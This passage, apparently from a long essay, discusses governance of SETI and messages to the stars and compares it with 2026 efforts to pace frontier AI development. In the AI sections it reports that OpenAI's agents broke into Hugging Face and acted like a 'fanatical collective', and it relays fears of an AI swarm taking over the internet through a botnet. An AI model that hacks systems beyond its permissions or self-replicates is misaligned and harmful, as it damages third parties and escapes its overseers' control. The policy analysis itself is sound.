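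The other question was how people would vote in a planet-wide referendum on replying. Fifty-six per cent would vote to initiate contact, 13 per cent would vote against, and 31 per cent chose neither. In a 2015 YouGov poll, also in the UK, 46 per cent favoured communicating with aliens and 33 per cent opposed it. Opposition was about two and a half times as large in the YouGov poll, so the result of a real referendum could depend heavily on how the question is worded.

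Hatfield and Trueblood acknowledge the survey's limits. It covered one country, during the turmoil over Brexit, and it made people pick a single method, when those they spoke to in person usually wanted a mixture. People at science festivals and schools also suggested flipping a coin, or leaving the decision to the Queen or David Attenborough, and a Member of Parliament said only that they did not want a referendum. The one real vote on a related subject was in Denver, Colorado, in 2010, when 82 per cent of voters rejected a seven-person city commission on UFOs.

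Hatfield and Trueblood recommend a process driven by a team of scientists nominated by different parts of the world. The team would take input from polls, citizens' assemblies and, ideally, elected politicians who specialise in science. They also endorse the old maxim that scientists should advise and not rule, which is hard to reconcile with having scientists drive the process. Whether a message is genuine is a scientific question, but the decision to risk answering it depends mostly on how much danger people will accept, and astronomers have no special authority on that.

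The COVID-19 pandemic began after the survey, and they treat it as a test case for first contact because it too was a worldwide crisis in which governments depended on scientists. In Britain, and as far as they know everywhere else, politicians decided on lockdowns themselves, and the public made little demand for a direct say. So even if people say in a survey that they would prefer scientists to decide, heads of government may still make the decision, particularly if nobody has agreed on another arrangement beforehand.

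### Whether to settle the procedure now

The best argument for leaving the procedure until later is that too much depends on what turns up. Chelsea Haramia, a philosopher at Spring Hill College, told Axe that the details of the right decision depend on facts about the aliens that nobody yet knows. The Academy's first rules show how setting rules early can go wrong, since they were written with radio signals from distant stars in mind.

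Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who looks for alien objects near the Earth, makes this criticism of them in *Protocol for Contact with Extraterrestrial Equipment* (2021). A radio conversation with even the nearest star system would take about a decade per exchange, he writes, but a visiting object could answer immediately. He thinks the UN should write a protocol for such a visit in advance, because a small research team should not be deciding on a whim. He would begin by observing the object passively and watching how it reacted to ordinary human activity. After that, the right course would depend on how the object behaved, so people would have to decide "in real time".

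Loeb says he later approached the UN and the International Astronomical Union about 3I/ATLAS, an interstellar object discovered in 2025 that most astronomers consider a comet.

Acting early also faces a political objection. Negotiating a treaty takes years of diplomats' time, and governments have more urgent uses for it. The countries with the largest telescopes and transmitters would have the most influence over the text, as Traphagan feared. A government that had signed a bad treaty might also be slow to reopen it after a detection made the faults obvious.

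These are good reasons not to draft a reply in advance, or even decide whether to send one, but much weaker reasons to leave open who decides. A country can settle who commands its army without knowing who will attack it. The 1995 draft similarly named a forum and a decision-maker and required the message to be published first, while leaving its content open. Haramia, though cautious, also thinks people should plan for what they can anticipate. Loeb's visiting object strengthens the case for settling who decides beforehand, because a probe that answers immediately would leave no time to argue about who was entitled to speak to it.

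An agreement binds only those who join it, and Garrett notes that neither states nor companies are parties to the protocols. He also warns that even a signal with no content could provoke self-appointed replies "on behalf of humanity." Even governments that wanted to hold back currently have no agreed procedure to follow.

### Consultation on AI in 2026

AI developers are in nearly the opposite position. Several international consultations on AI already exist, but no company has to wait for any of them before training or releasing a model.

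The UN General Assembly created two of them in an August 2025 resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. It publishes assessments of the evidence, which the resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not recommend that anybody stop. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments talk to each other and to companies, academics and campaigners, but it has no power to make rules. The resolution scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

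The Security Council is the only UN body involved whose resolutions can bind every member state, which makes it an attractive body to report to. Gertz had wanted his SETI committee to do so. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council on the risks of AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. But a briefing doesn't bind any state, and the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based, are permanent members and can veto any resolution that would restrict those companies.

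On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Axios reported that Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel resembles the duty to notify in Principle 3 much more than the duty to wait in Principle 7, because a government would use it after something had gone wrong. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and two governments can act faster than the 193 member states of the United Nations.

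The closest AI equivalent to Principle 7 comes from outside government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably.

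| Consultation | Who takes part | What it can decide | Must anyone wait for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The content of its own reports | No |
| Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, academics, campaigners | Nothing binding | No |
| Security Council briefing | 15 member states, with Altman and Amodei as speakers | Nothing by itself; the Council could later pass a resolution | No |
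| US-China channel and dialogue | Two governments | Whatever both agree to | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Anyone who signs | Nothing | It calls for developers to wait, but cannot make them |

In one respect, the Statement is stricter than Principle 7, which requires an astronomer only to wait until consultations reach some outcome. A developer who followed the Statement would have to wait for a favourable outcome. The Statement is therefore closer to the 2010 wording, which required signatories to seek consent.

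The Statement also leaves the same kind of gap, because it does not specify who would judge that scientists had reached a consensus or how much public support would be enough. A company could therefore cite sympathetic experts and a favorable poll to declare both conditions met, and its critics could keep denying it indefinitely. Governments could ask the UN's scientific panel to judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, but they would have to change its mandate first. Judging public support would require a survey in many countries, with the question and the required level of support fixed before anyone sees the answers. The two British polls on aliens show that asking about the same subject in a different way can produce quite different levels of opposition.

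## Sending messages without anyone's permission

The rule against replying doesn't cover messages sent to stars where nobody has detected anything, which people have been sending since the 1970s. Gertz complained in 2016 that no generally recognised law or treaty stopped anyone with a transmitter, including Kim Jong Un, from addressing the galaxy on behalf of all mankind.

### The messages so far

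Frank Drake, who ran the first search, also sent the most famous message. On 16 November 1974 he used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to transmit a simple picture, coded as ones and zeros, towards a cluster of stars about 24,000 light-years away. No answer could arrive for 48,000 years, so the message mainly demonstrated what the telescope could do. Most later senders chose closer stars.

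| Date | Message | Target | Sender | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1974 | Arecibo message | Star cluster M13 | Drake and colleagues, Arecibo | In about 24,000 years |
| August 1983 | Altair message | Altair | Two Japanese astronomers, Morimoto and Hirabayashi | About 1999 |
| May to July 1999 | Cosmic Call 1 | Four stars | Alexander Zaitsev's team, Evpatoria | 2051 to 2069 |
| August to September 2001 | Teen Age Message | Six stars | Zaitsev's team, Evpatoria | 2047 to 2070 |
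| July 2003 | Cosmic Call 2 | Five stars | Zaitsev's team, Evpatoria | 2036 to 2049 |
| February 2008 | Across the Universe | Polaris | NASA | 2439 |
| October 2017 | Sónar Calling GJ 273b | A planet of Luyten's Star | The Sónar music festival and METI International | March 2030 |

Zaitsev, a Russian radio engineer who coined the term METI in 2006, used a large dish in Crimea to send messages designed for a listener who might try to decode them. Some of the other messages seem to have been aimed mainly at people on Earth. NASA sent the Beatles song "Across the Universe" towards Polaris at too high a data rate for such a modest transmitter. Polaris is also a supergiant only 70 million years old, which leaves little time for anyone to have evolved there. In 2009 the organisers of Hello from Earth collected text messages from the public and beamed them at the star Gliese 581 without including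 any explanation of how to read them. In May 2025 the European Space Agency transmitted the *Blue Danube* waltz towards the Voyager 1 probe, more as a birthday celebration than an attempt at contact, although the signal continued into space beyond the probe.

The 2017 message was a more serious attempt. Its target is only about 12 light-years away, so a prompt reply could arrive in 2042. Of the messages in the table, only the one to Altair has had enough time for a reply, and nobody has reported one.

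Only the people who controlled the transmitters had to approve these messages. Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, apparently thought this was about right. According to Gertz, an opponent, Vakoch sought only the approval of "peers", not a broad consensus. His organisation would apply for time on a big transmitter, and referees would judge the application like any other astronomical proposal. Michaud, the retired diplomat who helped draft the Academy's rules, objected that calling attention to ourselves "is not science, but policy". Being good at judging telescope proposals gives referees no special competence to accept a danger on behalf of everyone else.

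In 2015 Breakthrough Message, a prominent project, offered a million dollars in prizes for the design of a message but pledged not to send one until after a wide debate at high levels of science and politics.

### Whether Earth has already given itself away

Supporters of METI often argue that a deliberate message adds little danger because it is too late to keep our presence secret. Earth has been leaking radio signals for more than a century, and Gertz estimates that 12,000 to 15,000 stars are close enough for the earliest signals to have reached them.

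David Brin, an astronomer and science fiction writer, calls this the "barn door" argument and rejects it because leaked signals are millions of times weaker than deliberate ones. Gertz agrees that aliens would need enormous receivers to pick up our broadcasts.

But both of them are thinking of television and radio, and radar is much stronger. In 2012 Jacob Haqq-Misra, Michael Busch, Sanjoy Som and Seth Baum compared METI with Earth's other transmissions. They found the messages so far had been brief and much harder to detect than the most powerful military and astronomical radars. They concluded that the benefits of using radio on Earth probably outweigh the harm of being noticed, but they thought the outcome of contact was too uncertain to decide whether anyone should begin large-scale, long-term messaging. Busch did not object to sending messages in principle. He designed a binary language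 that the Lone Signal project used in 2013, and a colleague who had never seen it took about twelve hours to decode a test message.

Their comparison supports the advocates on past messages, since a few hours of weak transmission hardly changed how visible Earth is. It gives less support to a permanent, powerful beacon. Gertz is consistent and wants to restrict radar too. Under his proposal, astronomers studying an asteroid would switch off their radar whenever the asteroid passed in front of a star within about 1,000 light-years.

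If leakage has already revealed us to aliens, a message adds little risk but also tells them less that is new. The biologist João Pedro de Magalhães avoids this problem by starting from the zoo hypothesis, the idea that aliens are watching us and have chosen to keep quiet. If they are, an invitation to talk would give them the new information that we would welcome an answer, without revealing our location. Vakoch has also suggested using METI to test the zoo hypothesis, with a date for each star by which a first reply could be expected. But if the hypothesis is false, an invitation might reach aliens who had not noticed us.

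### Whether one group may take the risk

Zaitsev's main argument, which he called the SETI paradox, was that no search can succeed if everyone listens and nobody transmits. This is a good reason for some civilization to transmit, but not necessarily for ours to go first. Any civilization we could detect is probably much older than ours, as Gertz points out, and might be better placed to take the risk. Jill Tarter expects long-lived aliens to be less violent than we are, but she still thinks we should only listen until our technology has advanced.

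Zaitsev also thought that silence was risky, because aliens might know how to save us from destroying ourselves. Seth Shostak has said that the dangers of contact are hypothetical and that he would rather accept them than have humanity "endlessly tremble at the sight of the stars". Stephen Hawking thought we should avoid attracting attention, given what happened to the Aboriginal people of Tasmania when a technologically stronger society arrived.

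Nobody can settle with evidence how dangerous transmitting is. Gertz admits that the risk cannot be measured along any parameter, so he cannot show that it is large. But the critics can argue that a message cannot be taken back, while a civilization that waits can still transmit next century. Zaitsev's reply works only if we need the aliens' help soon, and with a round trip of decades or centuries, that help would probably come too late anyway.

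Brin's objection would hold even if the risk were small. He argues that METI is an experiment on everybody, conducted without their consent. Vakoch answers that SETI already commits us to much the same thing, because after a detection there would be "no way to prevent a cacophony of responses from Earth." He may be right, but the difficulty of preventing later messages is an odd defence of sending the first one without authorisation. Gertz would prohibit both unauthorised first messages and unauthorised replies.

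Supporters and critics debated METI at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2015. In the same week, many SETI scientists signed a statement that a "worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion must occur before any message is sent." Gertz lists Brin, Michaud and Elon Musk among those who signed the petition against METI. No such discussion took place before the message to GJ 273b went out two years later.

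Gertz thinks the law already forbids sending messages to aliens without permission. He reads Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty as requiring international consultation before any experiment that might harm the Earth. That reading is generous, because the article concerns activities in space that might interfere with other countries' activities there, and Gertz concedes that the treaty doesn't explicitly address transmissions from the ground. He also suggests that beaming the whole internet to aliens, as some supporters were prepared to do, would break American rules on exporting militarily useful information, since aliens would count as foreign. The senders could answer that the internet is already public. More realistically, he suggests that American agencies act without waiting for a treaty. The communications regulator could ban the transmissions, and the National Science Foundation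 could refuse to let senders use its telescopes.

### Why the Academy's rules leave METI out

The Academy's 1995 draft for governments was meant to cover both kinds of message, but it stalled because no government would take it up. That doesn't explain why SETI scientists never adopted a similar rule for themselves, since they needed no government to do so.

The International Academy of Astronautics does not explain in its 2026 Declaration why it left METI out. The most likely reason is that the scientists disagreed about it. Shostak and Vakoch, who were both at the SETI Institute, disagreed with Michaud. In October 2006 *Nature* commented on a recent meeting of the Academy's SETI study group and warned that even contact with a benign civilization might have serious repercussions.

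The following year, the study group did adopt a measuring tool, the San Marino Scale, which rates a transmission from Earth by its strength and how much information it contains. People who disagreed about whether anyone should send messages could still agree on how to rate them.

### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each group decide for itself whether to send messages creates a problem separate from the dispute over whether METI is a good idea, and it arises even if every group is careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which any one of several groups can take a step that affects everybody. Each group acts if it estimates that the step would do more good than harm. Some groups will overestimate the step's value and others will underestimate it. The step happens as soon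 as one group favours it, so the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not, and their restraint made no difference once he acted.

In the model, a step has a true value V, which nobody knows, and each of N groups estimates V with a random error. If the step is in fact harmful, so that V is below zero, the chance that a particular group wrongly thinks it beneficial is

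p = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the probability that a group's error is smaller than x. The chance that at least one of the groups makes this mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each group independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly acting. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent, with five groups, and 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, with twenty. A harmful step can therefore be more likely than not even when each group is usually right.

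If the errors follow a normal distribution, each group has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong when the idea is rather bad, with a harm about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the errors. Groups are more likely to go wrong when the idea is only mildly bad. If the harm equals one standard deviation, each group goes wrong about 16 per cent of the time, and with four groups the chance that at least one goes wrong is roughly even.

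These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently, but real groups read the same papers and talk to each other. If all twenty relied on one faulty report, they would be right or wrong together and the danger would fall back to 5 per cent. If they belonged to four camps that each thought alike, it would be about 19 per cent. The groups may also differ in how cautious they are. If one of the twenty were an enthusiast who was as likely to act as not, the figure would rise to 81 per cent. This last case seems closer to METI, where the people who form an organisation to send messages are those who already like the idea.

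The online essay *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* shows how an enthusiast might justify sending a message. It proposes telling aliens not to run any computer code they receive from Earth, in case a hostile AI has taken over here and is sending copies of itself. If the AI then had to travel to the Andromeda galaxy by ship at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the warning would arrive about 280,000 years earlier. The essay also argues that an AI might treat us better if it expected aliens to punish it for mistreating its makers.

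The argument for sending the message is that it would cost little and could bring an enormous benefit, though the chance of success is tiny. One reader objected that the message would be a strong beacon, and another that it might give aliens the idea of building an AI. A supporter replied that people could transmit unilaterally, perhaps with private equipment, and that waiting for a consensus would take many years. He may well be right about the time. But someone who is sure that the benefits are enormous, when most informed people aren't, ought to consider that he may be the optimist in the model.

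### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias that comes from having many possible actors. They describe three ways to do this.

The groups can share their evidence and reasoning to try to reach agreement. This may not work, because people often still disagree after hearing everything, and sometimes someone wants to keep the information itself secret.

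A group can also correct its own estimate, much as an experienced bidder at an auction bids less, knowing that the winner has probably overestimated the prize. The group should ask how good the step would look if every other group had decided against it. In one version of the model, two groups should each act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four groups only if it is at least one standard deviation above. The groups don't need to communicate to do this, but few people can do such calculations for a real decision.

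Under the remaining method, everyone keeps their own opinion but defers to a law, an existing institution or a majority vote. When no vote is possible, a group can imagine one and act only if it thinks its side would win. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though nobody is likely to accept it.

It is harder to decide who should vote. The simplest rule under the model is to give a vote to everyone able to take the step. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this can exclude people who never acquired that ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. A vote among owners of interstellar transmitters would leave out nearly all of Brin's unwilling subjects.

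Their precedent is the 1974 moratorium, in which American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had discussed the dangers. The scientists kept to it until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines. Gertz also wants a similar conference on METI, with diplomats, historians and ethicists as well as astronomers. He expects the keenest supporters of METI to ignore the conference's decisions if they have no legal force.

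The main objection also comes from history, where much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a principle of conformity would not obviously have improved the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most officials with access to them would probably have voted against it. The reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Another, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues against treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects every kind of agent.

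Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones. A better answer, at least for METI, is that the public could judge Ellsberg's leak within his lifetime. If it had turned out badly, later officials could have learned from it. Nobody can learn much from a message to GJ 273b before 2042, and a disaster could leave nobody able to learn from it.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

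Frontier AI developers are also few in number, and each can take a step that affects everybody. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the AI blogger thezvi, gives the full text and reports 1,224 signatures as of the next day.

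The signatories write that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society may need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

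*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree about whether a slowdown will be necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan, while his colleague Leo Gao did so because he thinks the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow down.

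Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Andrew Trask counted 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, together about 4 per cent of the three companies' employees on LinkedIn. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI, was absent.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, found the wording too gentle. The letter opens by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed", and he said engineers would never describe a bridge that way if they disagreed about whether it had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapsing. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and necessary to get so many senior people to sign. The vagueness seems right for a letter that calls only for preparation, but it would be a serious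 fault in an agreement to slow down, since the parties would have to know what they had promised.

The unilateralist's curse explains only part of the developers' problem. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone is trying to serve the common good and that the group that acts has made an honest mistake. But an AI company may judge the danger correctly and go ahead anyway, because it expects a competitor to build the same thing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did.

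So the remedies differ. An honest optimist might change his mind after seeing other people's evidence or doing the arithmetic above. A company in a race already agrees about the danger and needs assurance that its rivals will slow down too. Even discussing a shared slowdown can be legally risky, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. Geoff Penington, another signatory from OpenAI, mentioned this as one of the difficulties.

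### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

In September the head of one of these companies asked for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he was convinced partly because AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its own successors. He was also convinced by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which he says had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

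Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make the models safer. He does not want to stop training. His plan has three steps:

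1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

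Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step is useful because an agreement to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. Amodei compares the step to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. It is also the only one of the three steps that a company can take without falling behind its competitors. Although Amodei thinks the industry is going too fast, he did not offer to slow Anthropic down alone.

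Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He had said something similar on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports that the attack had also made him pause training. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk also expressed support. Musk has endorsed restraint for both interstellar messages and AI, while running a company that builds AI. Early that month, the legislators behind three state AI laws had made a similar appeal in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

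The two governments that matter most were unimpressed. Alberto quotes Donald Trump as answering, "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. That complaint had some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown, which means China would be joining an agreement designed to keep it behind.

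Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, which applies here. When a project needs everyone's cooperation, any one participant can block it, so the most pessimistic one decides. They give the UN Security Council veto as an example. If five parties each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a worthwhile agreement to slow down, it would fail about 23 per cent of the time. The real chance of failure is surely higher, because Washington and Beijing object deliberately, not by random error.

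In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead during it.

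thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. It is a good question, because it separates the two problems. If he would, competition is what stops him. If he wouldn't, he simply thinks that building AI carefully is worth the risk, and people who disagree have Brin's complaint about consent.

thezvi also reports that the promise of employee-like access has not fully survived contact with reality. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, but developers have trade secrets to protect, and real access turns out to be expensive and annoying. If companies find the cheapest step of the plan this awkward, limits on the pace itself will be much harder to agree.

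### Who can act, and what they gain by it

Few groups can do either of these things, although a supporter of the AI warning thinks a small dish might be able to send a message if it pointed at a single star. Alberto sees two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, well ahead of the rest at the frontier of AI. Having few groups weakens the curse and makes agreement easier. But a company decides again with every new model, so five developers that each made four such decisions would have twenty chances to go wrong. If each decision had a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one would go wrong is back to 64 per cent. It would be somewhat lower in practice, because a developer's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of each other.

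Sending a message is cheap once somebody has built the transmitter, as the hobbyists and festival organisers have shown, but training a frontier model takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips. Gertz wanted to control METI through the transmitters, and a government could control AI through the chips in much the same way. The government's job would be easier in one respect, because training a frontier model takes far longer than the few hours of borrowed telescope time needed to send a message.

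People who want to message the stars have much less reason to hurry than AI companies do. The first person to message a star gets some publicity and no answer for decades, and loses almost nothing by waiting a few years for a debate. Breakthrough Message could promise to wait without worrying about losing a market to a rival. An AI company that waited might lose its customers, its investors and its best researchers. Persuasion alone might therefore stop most METI, but AI companies keep going even when they already accept the case for waiting.

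Harm from AI would show much sooner than harm from messaging extraterrestrials. If the message to GJ 273b was a mistake, nobody will find out before the 2040s, and the people who sent it may have died by then. Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents within days, and the attack helped change Amodei's mind in a single summer, whereas the debate over METI has barely moved in twenty years. Quick feedback is useful only while the early accidents are small enough to survive, and Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months leaves little time to pass a law. He therefore wants the companies to start agreeing on standards while legislators work.

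## What governments would do after a detection

The Declaration assumes that scientists will stay in charge after a detection and that governments will join in later, when someone has to decide about a reply. Ken Wisian and John Traphagan, the University of Texas researchers who commented on Gertz's treaty, think a powerful state might not wait that long. Wisian is a geophysicist and a retired US Air Force major general. SETI scientists usually treat listening as safe because it doesn't reveal where we are. In *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020), Wisian and Traphagan argue that listening still risks conflict between humans, who might fight over the channel to the aliens.

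### The case for expecting a struggle

The argument starts from realpolitik, the view that states pursue power and give way only to greater power. Aliens who can signal us have probably had technology for much longer than we have, so even a small part of their science might let one country dominate the rest.

Wisian (2020), in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*, explains why a government might think it could keep that science to itself. Exchanging messages with another star takes a large, complicated installation and specialised staff. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the world has a dozen such places, far fewer than the sites in Iraq that the American-led coalition chose to destroy in the Gulf Wars. A superpower might therefore try to protect its own access and cut off everyone else's, first by espionage and at worst by open war. Wisian and Traphagan expect international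 law to be a weak restraint, and they think a protocol written by scientists is "unlikely to be of any concern at all".

Any of this could happen even if the message were useless. Wisian says in Cooper and Donlin (2022), *Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?*, that the perception that it could be useful is what matters, and that "the actual facts are almost irrelevant". A government with no interest in aliens might also act because it feared that a rival was interested. Wisian and Traphagan claim that a war is possible and would be bad enough to plan for, but not that it is likely.

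Luke Matthews of the RAND Corporation had raised a similar worry in Anthropology News in 2019. He wrote that nuclear deterrence works as long as no country can win with a first strike, and that physics learned from aliens might let one do so. He also pointed out that a state could already be sending messages in secret, in which case only its own scientists would know where in the sky to listen for a reply, and in which year.

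Wisian and Traphagan want observatories to build relationships with local police, guard their perimeters and protect their staff and families. They suggest learning from places that already need protection, including nuclear plants, weapons laboratories and abortion clinics. In an article he wrote alone, Wisian puts more weight on cooperation. He would like a binding treaty, which he admits is unlikely. He would also like several countries to run SETI facilities jointly, with data links that no single country could cut.

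### Why a monopoly would be hard to get

An astronomer, a philosopher and a space lawyer wrote the main reply. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, find that the feared kind of contact needs nine things to be true at once:

1. The signal comes from one of the nearest stars.
2. It is a communication and not, say, waste heat from industry.
3. People can understand it.
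4. It is rich in information.
5. It is strong enough to carry that much information.
6. It is too weak for any but the largest telescopes.
7. A few exchanges are enough to learn new physics.
8. The new physics leads to a technology that beats everything else.
9. The technology is simple enough for us to build soon.

They attach no probabilities to these conditions. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the whole set would hold about once in 500 detections. The conditions aren't fully independent, since aliens who wanted us to understand them would probably also have plenty to say, but they would still be hard to meet together.

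The reply's best argument is that receiving a known signal doesn't require a big radio telescope. Those telescopes are expensive because they have to point almost anywhere and cover a huge range of frequencies. Once astronomers know a signal's position and frequency, a much simpler receiver will do, and engineers could convert ordinary satellite dishes or link several of them together. Wright and colleagues put the cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. A state that seized all dozen of Wisian's installations would still have to deal with thousands of dishes, which look much the same whether they are receiving television or an alien signal.

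Distance also makes a monopoly harder to maintain. Even with the nearest star, a message and its reply would take more than eight years, giving rivals that long to build whatever they lack. Most SETI targets are at least 200 light-years away, so the wait would usually be far longer.

Wright and colleagues also doubt that science learned from aliens would be much use. Medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons, because they had neither the physics nor the industry. If one country were advanced enough to use an alien discovery quickly, its rivals would probably be nearly as advanced and would copy it. Even a country with an alien weapon would still have to fear other countries' nuclear weapons.

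Their political objection is that states want other things besides power. A government that hid the discovery would give up the prestige of perhaps the greatest discovery in modern science. This objection seems right for a bare detection, which is worth little unless people know about it, but less convincing for a message that officials believe contains a weapon.

### Why guards might make things worse

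Wright and colleagues think that fortifying observatories would be expensive, ineffective and possibly dangerous. Astronomers from many countries share the large telescopes, and many of them could not work under nuclear-style security. The security would have to protect information, and nuclear weapons secrets leaked within a few years despite enormous efforts to keep them. Worse, outsiders might take new fences and guards as evidence that the astronomers had found something, which would create the suspicion that Wisian and Traphagan worry about.

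Wisian considers this reaction overblown. He told Cooper and Donlin that he had in mind ordinary measures for a public building, such as active-shooter training and keeping vehicles away from the lobby. Measures like these would not start a war. The objection is much stronger against armed perimeters, especially if they appeared suddenly. Both sides agree that the scientists may need protection.

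Wright and colleagues recommend sharing information instead of keeping it secret, so that there is nothing left to monopolise. Observatories would release raw data as soon as technically possible, as Breakthrough Listen largely does, so that a gap in the releases would alert other astronomers. Countries would place trusted researchers in each other's projects. Scientists would also brief officials before a detection, so that ministers would not have to rely on what they had seen in films. Wright and colleagues cite the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent because it lets members inspect each other's stations at any time.

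The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest. Wisian also told Cooper and Donlin that the best way to avoid locking down an observatory was to make sure no single country could control access to the information.

### What each argument depends on

Wisian and Traphagan's argument requires only that one government with the means to act believes that a message is valuable and that it can keep others out. Such a government could exist even if nearly everything in the reply is correct. But this argument is too modest a basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing the danger. A reader of Wisian's article also made a good point about the violent version. Countries tolerate each other's spy satellites because destroying one could start a war, and the same would be true of a rival's telescope.

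The argument by Wright and colleagues depends on the signal lasting, because a message that arrived only once might be contained, as Hippke and Learned accepted. Wright concedes something similar when he says that a one-way "encyclopedia galactica", a broadcast containing a civilization's knowledge, is the exception to his argument. The argument also depends on the finder sharing the coordinates, but Michaud, the retired diplomat, told Cooper and Donlin that a military or intelligence agency might pick up the signal first and stay quiet to avoid revealing what its equipment could do.

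Wright cites two cases as evidence that news gets out. The press had BLC1's coordinates and frequency before anyone had confirmed the signal, and the team behind a false alarm at China's FAST telescope in 2022 publicised it in a press release. Both cases came from open, international projects, and few of the scientists involved thought the signals were real. They are better evidence of how astronomers behave than of what a government would do with a message it took seriously.

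Their remedy also depends on their expectation that nobody could quickly turn the message into a weapon. If they are wrong, publishing the message would end the monopoly by giving everybody the weapon.

### Chips as a test

Wright and colleagues mention advanced AI as a possible exception to their argument, because people already understand it well enough that a hint from aliens "could confer profound and lasting advantages on the recipients". They add that countries have responded to the danger of monopoly in such fields by collaborating, but their example is ITER, a fusion project that includes both the United States and China, and they give no example from AI.

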